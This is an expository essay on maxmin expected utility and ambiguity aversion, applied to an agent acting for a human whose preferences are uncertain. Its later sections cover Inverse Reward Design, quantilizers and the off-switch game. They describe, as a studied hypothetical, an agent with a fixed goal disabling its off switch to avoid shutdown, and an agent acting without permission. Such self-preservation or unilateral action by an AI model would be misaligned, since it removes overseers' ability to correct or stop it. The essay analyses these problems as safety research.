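# Maxmin expected utility and deference: cautious choice when another's preferences are uncertain

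## Ambiguity and the worst-case rule

Maxmin expected utility is a rule for making decisions without a single reliable probability distribution. The decision maker considers a set of distributions, works out how well each option would do on average under each one, and chooses the option whose lowest average is highest. Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from a short list of axioms in *Maxmin expected utility* (1989), and it became one of the main models of cautious choice in economic theory.

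Economists mostly apply the worst-case rule to uncertainty about the world, such as the return on an investment. The problem is different when the uncertainty is about what another person wants. Suppose an agent acts for a human and cannot tell whether she would welcome a certain action. It can take the action, do nothing, or ask, by proposing the action and letting her approve or veto it. A pessimistic agent might ask, but it might also do nothing because it is pessimistic about her wishes, or act without permission because it fears the results of doing nothing. Which of these happens depends on the details of the rule.

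### Ellsberg's urn

The usual argument for keeping more than one distribution comes from Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and a winning bet pays $100. The bettor chooses between a bet on red and a bet on black, and then between a bet on "red or yellow" and a bet on "black or yellow". Ellsberg expected most people to choose red in the first case and "black or yellow" in the second. Later experiments, which Machina and Siniscalchi survey in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (2013), support his prediction.

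In both choices people prefer the bet whose odds they know, and each choice looks sensible by itself. The bet on red wins with probability one third, while the bet on black wins with a probability anywhere from zero to two thirds. The bet on black-or-yellow wins with probability two thirds, while the bet on red-or-yellow wins with a probability anywhere from one third to one.

However, no probability distribution fits both choices. Let r, k and y be the probabilities of red, black and yellow. If someone chooses by probabilities, preferring the bet on red to the bet on black implies that r > k, while preferring black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow implies that k + y > r + y, and so k > r. A different attitude to money would not reconcile the choices, because every bet pays $100 or nothing.

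The choices also violate the sure-thing principle of the statistician Leonard Savage, whose theory treats a rational person's beliefs as probabilities. Under that principle, a preference between two bets should not depend on the payoff in cases where both pay the same. A yellow ball pays nothing on either of the first two bets and $100 on either of the last two, so the change in its payoff should not affect the preference, but the preference reverses.

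Economists call this kind of uncertainty, in which the agent has no single probability distribution it is prepared to rely on, ambiguity. Ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds over unknown ones, is common but not universal. In experiments that Machina and Siniscalchi describe, MacCrimmon and Larsson varied the share of red balls between 20 and 50 per cent and found the flip most often at 33 per cent, where the known chance is in the middle of the unknown range. Ellsberg thought that many people would prefer the unknown odds when the chance of winning was small, say one in ten. Kahn and Sarin found a similar pattern with losses, where their subjects tended to prefer ambiguity when the chance of escaping the loss was small. A worst-case rule therefore does not describe well how people choose in general, though someone could still build it into an agent on purpose.

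### The rule

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) explain the urn choices in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, the working paper behind the 1989 article. In their account, the bettor has too little information to form one prior, so the bettor considers a set of priors and judges each bet by its lowest expected utility over the set.

To write this down takes four terms. A state is one way in which the doubtful matter could turn out, here the colour of the ball. An act (the formal name for an option) assigns a result to every state. A utility function u gives each result a number for how much the agent wants it. And a prior P is one probability distribution over the states, which the agent holds before new evidence arrives. With C for the set of priors, an act f is worth

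V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)],

where E_P[u(f)] is the expected utility of f under P. The agent chooses the act with the largest V.

Gilboa and Schmeidler take C to be closed and convex, and some writers call such a set a credal set. Closed means that C includes its boundary, so some prior in C gives the minimum expected utility. Convex means that if two priors belong to C, every weighted average of them does too. Requiring convexity does not change any decision, because the expected utility under an average of two priors lies between the expected utilities under each, so including the averages never lowers the minimum.

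For the urn, let utility equal dollars and let C contain every prior that gives red a probability of one third. If b is the number of black balls, the four bets come out like this:

| Bet | Expected value | Range as b goes from 0 to 60 | Maxmin value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 100 × 30/90 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Black | 100 × b/90 | 0 to 66.7 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 100 × (90 − b)/90 | 33.3 to 100 | 33.3 |
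| Black or yellow | 100 × 60/90 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

Red beats black and black-or-yellow beats red-or-yellow, as Ellsberg expected.

The worst prior differs between bets. The agent evaluates the bet on black as though the urn held no black balls, and the bet on red-or-yellow as though all sixty unknown balls were black. These assumptions contradict each other, but the agent need not believe either, because the theory uses each one only to evaluate a particular bet. Likewise, when the options are to act, to stop and to ask, each has its own worst case.

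The rule also doesn't have to be as harsh as it looks in the table. Machina and Siniscalchi point out that the same ranking follows from any set of probabilities that keeps red at one third and lets black range from somewhat below one third to somewhat above it. Suppose the agent considers only urns with 25 to 40 black balls. The bet on black is then worth 27.8 and the bet on red-or-yellow 55.6, each still slightly less than the alternative it is compared with.

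### The axioms

The formula follows from conditions on how the agent ranks acts. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's framework, an act can yield lotteries with known odds as well as fixed prizes, so two acts can be mixed. In each state, a half-and-half mixture of f and g yields a fair coin toss between the outcomes of f and g in that state. Other weights correspond to a biased coin.

Several of the conditions also appear in ordinary expected utility theory. The ranking is complete, so the agent can compare any two acts, and transitive, so if f ranks at least as high as g, and g at least as high as h, then f ranks at least as high as h. Continuity rules out infinitely good or bad acts by requiring that, if f ranks above g and g above h, then f mixed with a small enough share of h still ranks above g, and h mixed with a small enough share of f still ranks below g. Monotonicity means that if f's result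 is at least as good as g's in every state, then f ranks at least as high as g.

Ordinary theory adds full independence. Under this axiom, an agent prefers f to g exactly when they prefer a mixture of f with any third act h to the same mixture of g with h. The urn shows how an ambiguity-averse agent violates this axiom. The agent is indifferent between the bet on black and the bet on yellow because each is worth 0. Suppose we mix each bet half and half with the bet on yellow. Mixing the bet on yellow with itself leaves it unchanged, so it is still worth 0. Mixing black with yellow gives a half chance of $100 if either colour comes up. Since one of the two comes up with probability two thirds under every prior in C, this mixture is worth 33.3. Full independence would require the agent to be indifferent between the two mixtures, even though one is worth 33.3 and the other 0.

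The mixture ranks higher because it hedges. The bet on black fails when the ball is yellow and the bet on yellow fails when it is black, so the mixture does not depend on the unknown proportion. Gilboa and Schmeidler make this preference for mixtures an axiom, uncertainty aversion: if the agent is indifferent between f and g, it ranks any mixture of them at least as high as either.

Maxmin expected utility replaces full independence with certainty-independence, in which h must be a constant act, one that pays the same in every state. If the bets on red and black are each mixed half and half with a sure $40, they are worth 36.7 and 20, so the agent still prefers red. A constant adds the same amount to the expected utility under every prior, so the worst prior stays the worst and there is nothing to hedge. A drawback of the axiom is that it makes the agent exactly as cautious over small stakes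 as over large ones, because doubling all utilities doubles an act's worth, and adding a constant to all of them raises its worth by that constant. Some of the rival rules in a later section relax the axiom for such reasons.

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa raised what Machina and Siniscalchi call the standard argument against Ellsberg's choices. Suppose there are two packages of bets. In the first, a fair coin decides between the bet on red and the bet on black-or-yellow. In the second, it decides between black and red-or-yellow. Anyone with the usual preferences likes red better than black, and black-or-yellow better than red-or-yellow, so presumably they should prefer the first package. But the two packages are the same gamble, because each gives exactly a 50 per cent chance of $100 whatever colour is drawn.

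A maxmin agent can answer that the word "presumably" reintroduces full independence. The parts of the black package are worth 0 and 33.3, an average of 16.7, but the package is worth 50 because its parts hedge each other. This reply seems right, but it assumes that the agent values the coin and the draw together. If the coin lands first and assigns it the bet on black, the agent holds a bet it considers worthless and no longer has the hedge. Brewer replied differently in 1963, arguing that Raiffa's comparison applies only to someone who is free to bet on either side of an event.

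### From choices to a set of priors

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that an agent's ranking satisfies the five conditions (completeness with transitivity, continuity, monotonicity, uncertainty aversion and certainty-independence) if and only if there are a utility function u and a non-empty, closed and convex set C such that the agent ranks acts by V. The set C is unique if the agent is not indifferent among all acts. The function u is unique up to the choice of a zero point and a unit.

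The proof in the working paper also constructs the set of priors C. Among constant acts, certainty-independence is equivalent to full independence, so the classical theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern supplies the utility function u. The agent regards each remaining act as exactly as good as some constant act, and the utility of that constant act is the remaining act's value. The axioms imply that multiplying an act's utilities by a positive number multiplies its value by the same number, and that adding a constant to its utilities adds the same constant to its value. Uncertainty aversion implies that the value of a sum is never below the sum of the values. Given these properties, a separation argument (the geometric fact that a plane can divide two convex sets that do not overlap) yields a prior for each act under which that act's expected utility equals its value and every other act's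 expected utility is at least its own value. C consists of these priors, their averages, and the boundary of the resulting set.

In the urn example, we can work out the agent's set of probabilities by hand. Suppose the agent would swap a bet on black for a ticket with a known chance of winning $100 only if that chance is at least 27.8 per cent, and would swap a bet against black only if the chance is at least 55.6 per cent. Then the lowest probability it gives to black is 27.8 per cent and the highest is 100 − 55.6, or 44.4 per cent. These correspond to the 25 and 40 balls in the earlier example.

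The result does not depend much on the lottery tickets, since Casadesus-Masanell, Klibanoff and Ozdenoren gave axioms for the same rule in Savage's setting, where acts pay plain outcomes. A more serious reservation is that the theorem establishes only that the agent behaves as if it took a minimum over C. An agent could satisfy every axiom without containing anything like a list of priors. Nehring (2016) stresses that formal inference from choices alone cannot get beyond behaviour, and he doubts the psychological stories that a formula suggests.

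### Information or attitude

C might represent only the agent's information, as the set of distributions that the evidence leaves open, or it might also include the agent's attitude to that information. Gilboa and Schmeidler allow for more than one reading. They present C mainly as a generalisation of one person's prior, but add that it could be the set of possible distributions in a statistical problem.

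Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues (2008), in *Attitude toward imprecise information*, observe that the 1989 model cannot decide the matter because it leaves out the agent's information, which they add. Their agent ranks pairs (P, f), where P is the set of distributions that the information allows and f is an act. Under axioms close to the originals, the agent judges each act by its minimum expected utility over a second set, φ(P). Two further axioms make φ(P) a selection from P. The first is that an agent who knows the exact distribution cares only about the resulting odds. The second is that if one act is at least as good as another under every distribution in P, it is also at least as good under P as a whole. The agent is as pessimistic as its information permits when φ(P) is all of P, and maximises ordinary expected utility when φ(P) is a single distribution.

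With some more axioms the selection takes a simple form: the agent shrinks P towards its centre until a fraction ε of its size remains. An act is then worth

ε × (lowest expected utility over P) + (1 − ε) × (expected utility at the centre of P).

For the urn, P runs from 0 to 60 black balls and its centre is 30. At ε = ½ the agent behaves as though there were between 15 and 45 black balls. The bet on black is then worth 16.7 and the bet on red-or-yellow 50, while red stays at 33.3 and black-or-yellow at 66.7. Any ε above zero produces Ellsberg's pattern. Ellsberg had described his subjects similarly, as people who act as if the worst were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply, though they do not expect it.

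Two agents in doubt about a human's wishes may be equally hesitant, one because the human has told it very little and the other because its ε is high. An observer cannot tell which explanation applies from choices made on one body of information. Better information can shrink P, and if it shrinks P to a single distribution, the hesitation ends whatever ε is. While P contains more than one distribution, an agent with a high ε stays more cautious than one with a low ε on the same information.

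*Objective and Subjective Rationality* separates belief from attitude in a different way, using a single set of priors for two rankings. The stricter one ranks f at least as high as g only if f does at least as well under every prior in the set, which leaves many pairs of acts unranked. The maxmin ranking covers those pairs too. On this view, the set determines which comparisons the agent can defend to anyone, and using the minimum is a further decision about what to do when the priors disagree.

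### Ambiguity aversion is not risk aversion

Risk aversion and ambiguity aversion both make an agent cautious, and they are easily confused. Risk aversion is a dislike of spread when the odds are known, and it is represented by the curvature of u. Suppose a risk-averse agent's utility is the square root of the dollars it receives, and it has a single prior that gives each colour a probability of one third. A fair coin toss for $100 has an expected utility of 5, the same as a sure $25, so the agent would accept $25 in place of a gamble that pays $50 on average. Yet it does not show Ellsberg's pattern, because it is indifferent between $100 bets on red and black (3.33 each) and between $100 bets on red-or-yellow and black-or-yellow (6.67 each).

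Suppose an ambiguity-averse agent's utility equals dollars and its C is the full set from the table. It values the coin toss at $50, the average payoff, and the bet on black at $0.

Gajdos and colleagues show that, under their axioms, one agent is more averse to imprecise information than another exactly when its selected set φ(P) contains the other's for every P. The comparison doesn't depend on their utility functions. Someone who wants an agent to be wary of unknown odds in particular therefore has to give it a wider set, because changing its utility function won't have that effect.

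The widest possible set contains every distribution over the states. For any act, it includes the distribution that puts all probability on the state with the worst result, so the act's lowest expected utility is the utility of that result. Ranking acts by this worst result is the minimax criterion of the statistician Abraham Wald, who in 1950 thought it generally reasonable when no prior exists or the experimenter does not know it. The criterion gives no guidance on the four urn bets, because each pays nothing for at least one colour and so scores 0. It makes no use of the information that thirty balls are red. The maxmin agent can distinguish between the bets only because its set excludes some distributions.

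## Describing what someone might want as a set of possibilities

Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem describes an agent that has one utility function and does not know the state. An agent that acts for a human may instead know exactly what each option will do, but not how much she will like the result. The maxmin rule still applies if we treat her preferences as part of the state.

### Preferences as states

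Suppose the agent has a list of utility functions that the human might have, u₁, u₂ and so on. A state now specifies which of them is hers, along with anything else the agent does not know. The agent always wants her to be satisfied, so in the state where she has uᵢ, a result is worth whatever uᵢ gives it. A prior P assigns a probability to each candidate function, and an option f is worth

V(f) = min over P in C of Σᵢ P(uᵢ) × E[uᵢ(f)],

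where E[uᵢ(f)] is the expected utility of f if the human has uᵢ.

Suppose an agent is deciding whether to cancel a subscription that the human seems not to use. Cancelling is worth 10 if she would welcome it and −20 if she would not, and leaving it alone is worth 0. If C contains every probability from 0.7 to 0.9 that she would welcome it, the worst prior is 0.7, which gives cancelling an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. This is more than 0, so the agent cancels.

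Economists who study flexibility already treat possible tastes as states. David Kreps modelled a person who picks a menu today and an item from it later, and who prefers longer menus because she is unsure what she will want. In his model, her choices do not determine a single list of possible tastes. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001) showed that the list is unique if the menus contain lotteries and the later choice follows expected utility. Their central model averages over the possible tastes, while *Maxmin Expected Utility on a Subjective State Space* (Cerreia-Vioglio, 2009) uses the worst case instead. In all of this work the person is unsure about her own future tastes, whereas here the agent is unsure about someone else's.

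A simpler approach leaves out the priors and takes the minimum directly over the candidate utility functions. Maccheroni (2002), in *Maxmin under risk*, gave conditions under which a person ranks lotteries by

V(f) = min over u in U of E[u(f)],

where U is a set of utility functions. By this formula cancelling the subscription is worth −20, and the agent leaves it alone. The two formulas agree when C is the widest possible set, the one that contains every distribution over the candidates. So an agent that takes the direct minimum ignores whatever it knows about which candidates are likely. A far-fetched candidate counts as much as a plausible one, and a great deal depends on who wrote the list.

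Both formulas can make an agent prefer a coin toss to choosing an option outright. Suppose the human likes either tea or coffee, the agent has no idea which, and the right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Tea and coffee each have a worst case of 0, but a fair coin toss between them has an expected value of 0.5 whichever she likes. Cerreia-Vioglio defends this preference by arguing that a pessimist who picks a drink already expects to pick the wrong one, so tossing the coin can only help. The argument is less convincing when the agent is choosing for someone else who knows the answer and could be asked.

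Putting preferences into the state also weakens the support that the 1989 axioms give to the rule. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's framework, a result has the same utility in every state, but here tea is worth 1 in one state and 0 in another. Describing the results more fully, as "tea for someone who likes tea" and "tea for someone who does not", would give each result a constant utility, but the axioms would then require the agent to rank impossible acts, such as one that delivers "tea for someone who likes tea" when the other person dislikes tea. Certainty-independence, the axiom about mixing with constant acts, requires acts that satisfy the other person equally whatever she wants.

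One response is to drop the assumption that an outcome has the same value in every state. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) does this in a model where only the human knows her utility function and a robot learns from her choices. The robot learns a utility for whole acts, without separating her beliefs from her tastes. That helps with learning, but a maxmin agent must still be able to compare how good one result is under u₁ with how good another is under u₂.

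### Zeros and units

The arbitrary zero and unit of a utility function don't affect how options are ranked in the 1989 theorem, because there is only one function and any change to its zero or unit applies in every state. With several candidate functions, each has its own arbitrary zero and unit, and the minimum across the functions depends on both.

Suppose u₁ assigns 3 to option A and 1 to option B, while u₂ assigns 0 to A and 1 to B. The rows of the table below differ only in how we write u₂. In every row, a human with u₁ prefers A and a human with u₂ prefers B.

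| Version of u₂ | Values of A and B under u₂ | Lowest value of A and B | Minimum picks | Average of A and B | Average picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | B | 1.5 and 1 | A |
| Add 5 | 5 and 6 | 3 and 1 | A | 4 and 3.5 | A |
| Add 5, then divide by 10 | 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.5 and 0.6 | B | 1.75 and 0.8 | A |
| Multiply the original by 10 | 0 and 10 | 0 and 1 | B | 1.5 and 5.5 | B |

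Adding 5 to u₂ reverses the maxmin agent's choice. It doesn't affect an agent that averages the two functions with equal weights, because the constant raises both averages by 2.5. But a change of unit can change the averaging agent's choice, as the last row shows. Both agents therefore need a common unit for the candidates, and the maxmin agent also needs a common zero.

The human's choices can show whether u₁ or u₂ fits her better, but they can't show how a 3 under u₁ compares with a 3 under u₂, because she has at most one of these functions.

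### Putting the candidates on one scale

The most common solution is to pick a baseline outcome, usually that of doing nothing, score it zero under every candidate utility function, and measure gains and losses from it. Any constant added to a function then cancels out, but the baseline doesn't settle what units each function uses. It also assumes that doing nothing is equally good for the human whichever function she has.

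Suppose B in the table means doing nothing, and score doing nothing at zero. Then A is worth 2 under u₁ and −1 under u₂, so its lowest value is −1 and the agent does nothing. If A means doing nothing instead, B is worth −2 under u₁ and 1 under u₂, so its lowest value is −2 and the agent again does nothing. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes the general pattern. When one of two options scores zero under every candidate, an agent that judges each option by its lowest value across the candidates will pick that one unless the other option scores above zero under all of them. With a set of priors the condition is milder, because the other option needs only a positive expected gain under each prior.

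Another repair rescales each function so that its worst option scores 0 and its best scores 1. This fixes the units as well as the zeros, but it assumes that the human has the same amount at stake under every candidate. A candidate under which she slightly prefers one font to another gets the same range as one under which the wrong choice ruins her.

The scores also depend on options the agent doesn't pick. Suppose only A and B are available, and u₁ gives them 1 and 0 while u₂ gives them 0 and 1. Each has a lowest score of 0, so they tie. Now add an option that u₁ values at 1 and u₂ at −9. A then scores 0.9 under u₂, which raises its lowest score to 0.9 while B's stays at 0, and the agent picks A. If u₁ instead values the extra option at −9 and u₂ at 0, B scores 0.9 under u₁ and the agent picks B.

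Certainty equivalents avoid this dependence on the list of options. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount of money that someone would find exactly as good. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, analyse a person who is unsure which utility function for money to use, and who values a gamble p at

V(p) = inf over v in W of c(p, v), with c(p, v) = v⁻¹(E_p[v]).

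Here W is the set of candidate functions, inf means the minimum (or the limit, if no candidate attains it), and v⁻¹ converts a utility back into dollars. In their example, a gamble pays $0 or $10,000 with equal chances. The person thinks it could be worth anything from $3,500 to $4,500 to her, and she will pay at most $3,500. If we add 5 to one of the functions or double it, the conversion back into dollars undoes the change.

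This rule is cautious about gambles but not about sure amounts, because $3,000 for certain is worth $3,000 under every function. It can therefore explain a well-known departure from expected utility. Most people prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, yet many of them also prefer a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000, even though the second pair simply divides the chances of winning in the first by four. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues reproduce this pattern with only two functions. The 80 per cent chance of $4,000 is worth about $2,904 under the less favourable function, which is less than the sure $3,000. In the second pair, neither option is certain, and the lowest value is about $535 for the 20 per cent chance of $4,000 and about $530 for the 25 per cent chance of $3,000, so the rule favours the riskier gamble. In Maccheroni's model, even a sure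 outcome can have several values, so certainty has no special status.

Certainty equivalents work well when the agent is uncertain about how much risk someone will accept, because more money is better under every candidate utility function. To use them when it is uncertain whether a human would welcome an action, the agent has to ask what gain or loss of money would be as good or bad for her as the action, and assume that a dollar matters equally to her under every candidate. If she hardly cares about money under one candidate, even her mild dislikes will be equivalent to very large losses, and that candidate will usually determine the minimum.

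Each repair therefore adds a comparison that the preferences themselves don't contain. This comparison is explicit in Cerreia-Vioglio's 2009 theorem, which covers any complete and continuous ranking of lotteries in which a mixture of two equally good lotteries is at least as good as either. One can represent such a ranking as a minimum over utility functions if another function first converts each expected utility. He writes that this function, among other things, puts the evaluations into "the same units of account".

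The set of utility functions may also describe the human's own indecision rather than the agent's ignorance of her wishes. Some people cannot compare certain options, and economists represent such a person by several utility functions, saying that she prefers p to q only if every function ranks p above q. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, their rule is the only way to complete such a ranking if she follows the principle "when in doubt, go with certainty". The agent can learn her wishes by asking, but if she is undecided, making her answer may only produce noise. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a human who has to choose between options she cannot compare will look irrational to the agent, since she may choose differently each time.

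### When doing nothing scores zero

Measuring each action against doing nothing makes inaction safe by definition. Suppose a pipe is leaking in the human's flat while she is away, and the agent can shut off the water. On one hypothesis, she cares about the floor, and leaving the water on will cost her $1,000. On the other, she plans to tear out the floor and cares only about some plants watered from the same supply, which are worth $50 to her and will die if the water goes off.

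If the agent measures losses from an undamaged flat with living plants, shutting off the water has a worst case of −50 and doing nothing has a worst case of −1,000, so the agent shuts off the water without permission. If it measures from doing nothing, shutting off the water is worth +1,000 on one hypothesis and −50 on the other, and doing nothing is worth 0 on both. The agent then lets the pipe leak, because it treats the ruined floor as a missed gain rather than a loss.

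The two cases have the same hypotheses, dollar amounts and pessimism, and differ only in where zero is set. So whether a pessimistic agent intervenes or does nothing can depend on a choice of zero point that its designer may have made without much thought. A narrower set of priors reduces the problem. If every prior gives the first hypothesis a probability of at least 5 per cent, shutting off the water has an expected value of at least 0.05 × 1,000 − 0.95 × 50 = 2.5 even when measured relative to doing nothing, so the agent acts.

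Using the status quo as a baseline still has some merit when the human has arranged things as she likes and most unrequested changes would make them worse. It is much harder to defend when she has hired the agent to prevent harm. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2024), in *Caution and reference effects*, connect cautious utility with loss aversion and the endowment effect, the tendency to demand more for something one owns than one would pay to get it. An agent that measures outcomes from the status quo similarly favors keeping things as they are.

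### Inverse Reward Design

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built an early system that works through all of these steps, from the set of candidates to the choice of baseline. They address the problem that a designer writes a reward function with particular situations in mind, but the robot then encounters others. In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly, preferably using dirt paths and keeping off the grass. She doesn't think about lava, so a robot that maximises her reward function literally may drive through it.

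The proposal is to treat the function that Alice wrote, the proxy, as evidence about what she wants. A reward here is a weighted sum of features, w · φ, where φ counts things like the squares of grass on a route and w gives the weight of each. The main assumption is that Alice is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to behaviour that is good by her true weights w* in the environment she had in mind. If φ̃ stands for the average features of the behaviour that the proxy w̃ produces in that training environment, then

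P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w* · φ̃),

where β expresses how good a designer she is. Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior, a probability distribution over true weights given the proxy.

The training environment contains no lava, so every possible weight on lava fits Alice's proxy equally well. The posterior therefore narrows down the weights on grass and dirt but leaves the weight on lava as uncertain as before. Calculating the posterior exactly is impractical because it requires solving a planning problem for every proxy that Alice might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it, either by sampling a limited number of proxies or by pretending that the robot has watched an expert behave as the proxy recommends.

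The robot draws a sample of weights from the posterior and chooses the route with the highest worst-case reward across the sample. Averaging over the posterior would waste this information about uncertainty, since planning for the average reward is the same as planning for the average weights. In the terms used above, the robot takes a direct minimum over utility functions. It has a single distribution, and the posterior probabilities affect its choice only through which weights are sampled. The sample size therefore implicitly determines how cautious the robot is. A candidate with a posterior probability of 5 per cent appears in about 40 per cent of samples of 10, but in more than 99 per cent of samples of 100.

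The minimum can apply to a whole route or to each step separately. Applying it to each step is more conservative, because a different candidate can be the worst at each one. It was also substantially more robust in a preliminary comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that this is due to sampling, because with a minimum over the whole route, a single sampled candidate has to represent the worst case for every type of terrain at once.

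They also compared three baselines. If the starting position scores zero, the robot tends to stay where it is when it is very unsure. If the average features from training score zero, it falls back on behaviour like what the proxy produced in training. The third baseline adjusts each candidate for the total reward available on all routes. The training average did best, so staying put was not the best way to be cautious even in this small world. They attribute the result to the similarity between the training and test maps, and expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

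The main tests used a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared how often the cautious robot and a robot that followed the proxy literally entered lava squares. In one version, the robot could detect lava as a separate feature that the proxy ignored. In another, two sensors had always agreed during training, but at test time one registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. The cautious robot entered lava less often in both versions, and in the second it headed for the target that both sensors identified.

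They then removed the feature for lava and gave the robot 50 raw measurements per square. The cautious robot still avoided lava when Alice's proxy was a linear function of those measurements. All the methods did worse when the proxy relied on a classifier that sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target.

These simulations are small and the designers are simulated too, so they mainly show that the mechanism works when its assumptions hold. The method needs a list of candidates that includes something close to the true reward. It also makes the robot avoid good surprises as well as bad ones. A robot with no information about gold or lava will avoid a pot of gold just as it avoids lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be key to solving this.

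*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) continued this work by having the agent ask the designer questions. It also makes explicit that the set of possible true rewards can differ from the set of proxies, so the agent can consider wishes that its designer cannot write down. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) still lists several ways to plan cautiously from the posterior, including taking the worst case per state or per route, and comparing with baseline features, where the baseline remains a design choice.

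### What goes into the set

In Lavaland, caution meant keeping to familiar ground. With a different set of candidates, the same pessimism can look quite different, as it does in the quantilizer, a type of agent Jessica Taylor proposed in a paper for a 2016 workshop. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where she worked, announced the paper in *New paper* (2015). Taylor was concerned about an agent whose stated goal omits something its operators care about, such as one that tries to make money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash.

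A quantilizer takes a stated utility function U, a trusted distribution D over actions, such as those a human might take, and a fraction q. It ranks the actions by U, keeps the top fraction q of D, and samples one in proportion to its probability under D. With q = 0.1 it draws from the best tenth of what the human might do. With q = 1 it imitates the human, and as q approaches zero it approaches an ordinary maximiser limited to actions the human might take.

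Let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a, where c can be any non-negative function. The quantilizer chooses each action at most 1/q times as often as D does, so its expected cost is at most 1/q times the expected cost under D. This holds for every such cost function, so nobody has to know what the stated goal left out. Suppose D is uniform over 1,000 actions, one of which has a hidden cost of $1 million. Someone who follows D loses $1,000 on average. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 loses at most $10,000 on average, whereas a maximiser loses the full $1 million if the costly action scores highest on U.

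We can read this as a maxmin problem about preferences. The human's true utility is U − c, and the set contains every non-negative c whose average under D is at most some number k. For an agent that chooses actions with probabilities S, the worst c puts all of the cost on the action that S favours most relative to D. The agent's guaranteed value is then

E_S[U] − k × max over a of S(a)/D(a).

Taylor proved that, for a given limit on the ratio S(a)/D(a), quantilizing gives the highest expected U. A commenter on *explained simply quantilizers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, thinks this theorem is the important part of the work. On that reading, quantilizing suits cases where a safe policy is easy to specify and all we know about the cost is that it is never negative.

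Other sets lead to other behaviour. Suppose the agent knows only that the hidden part of an action's value lies between −5 and 0. Every action's worst case is then U − 5, so the most pessimistic agent maximises U. Or suppose the hidden part can be arbitrarily good or bad, and the agent knows only that its average under D is at least −k. Moving any probability away from D could then give up an enormous benefit and cause enormous harm, so the only safe policy is to imitate D exactly. The same rule can therefore produce a maximiser, a quantilizer or an imitator, none of which stops or asks.

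The quantilizer's guarantee also depends on how safe D is. If a human's behaviour occasionally leads to disaster, ten times its expected cost may be far too much. The guarantee weakens further when decisions are repeated. If an agent quantilizes two decisions separately with q = 0.1, and the cost depends on the combination, the bound rises from 10 to 100 times the expected cost under D. In a 2026 discussion in Forethought's newsletter, one participant called training a quantilizer in practice an open problem.

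### The worst hypothesis and the worst-off person

The formula min over i of uᵢ(f) is also commonly used with each uᵢ belonging to a different person, in which case the rule favours whoever does worst. Some of the language in decision theory blurs the difference between the two uses. Maccheroni, quoted by Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, describes his decision maker as someone whose most pessimistic self "gets the upper hand over the others".

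In the original example, A gives 3 and 0 and B gives 1 and 1. If the numbers belong to two people, choosing B makes one of them give up 2 so that the other can gain 1. Someone might defend this on grounds of fairness, and the person who gains is real. If the numbers belong to two hypotheses about one person, at most one hypothesis is true. If she turns out to have u₁, she has lost 2 from the choice of B and nobody has benefited. Someone defending B then has to argue that the agent cannot rule out u₂ and that the mistake would be worse in that case.

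If u₁ and u₂ are hypotheses about one human's preferences, an agent that becomes 99 per cent sure of u₁ has good reason to give u₂ less weight, and it should ignore u₂ if it becomes certain. If they are the preferences of two people, learning more about one person is no reason to ignore the other. Likewise, a truthful answer from a single human can settle which hypothesis is right, but truthful answers from two people with opposed interests do not resolve their conflict.

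Whether a set of utility functions describes several people or one person's possible preferences, the functions need a common zero and unit. For several people, this is the old problem of comparing one person's welfare with another's, and for one person it is the problem of comparing her possible selves. Because these problems differ, an argument for protecting the worst-off does not justify pessimism about what a single user wants. This applies to the argument machine-learning researchers make when they train a model for its worst-off group of users.

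## Act, stop or ask: one decision with an uncertain human

The robot in Lavaland had to guess what its designer wanted because it had no way to ask her. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a single decision in which asking is possible. It starts from the worry that almost any fixed goal gives a machine a reason to disable its off switch, because the machine can't reach the goal once it is off. The paper examines whether a machine would leave the switch alone if it was unsure what the human wanted and treated her decisions as evidence.

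### The off-switch game

The agent is considering one action, which is worth u to the human. She knows u but can't simply write it down for the agent. The agent moves first and has three options:

| Option | What happens | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Act | The agent goes ahead without giving her a chance to object | u |
| Stop | The agent switches itself off | 0 |
| Ask | The agent proposes the action and waits | u if she approves, 0 if she vetoes |

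The agent's only aim is to maximize the human's payoff, so the two have no conflict of interest and differ only in what they know.

Suppose the human never errs, so that she approves when u is zero or more and vetoes when it is negative. Asking then pays u or 0, whichever is larger, which we can write as max(u, 0). For an agent with one prior, the advantage of asking over the better of the other two options is

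Δ = E[max(u, 0)] − max(E[u], 0).

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the prior gives some probability to u > 0 and some to u < 0. Asking beats acting by the losses that her vetoes prevent, and it beats stopping by the gains that her approvals allow. Δ is the smaller of these two amounts:

Δ = min{P(u < 0) × E[−u | u < 0], P(u > 0) × E[u | u > 0]}.

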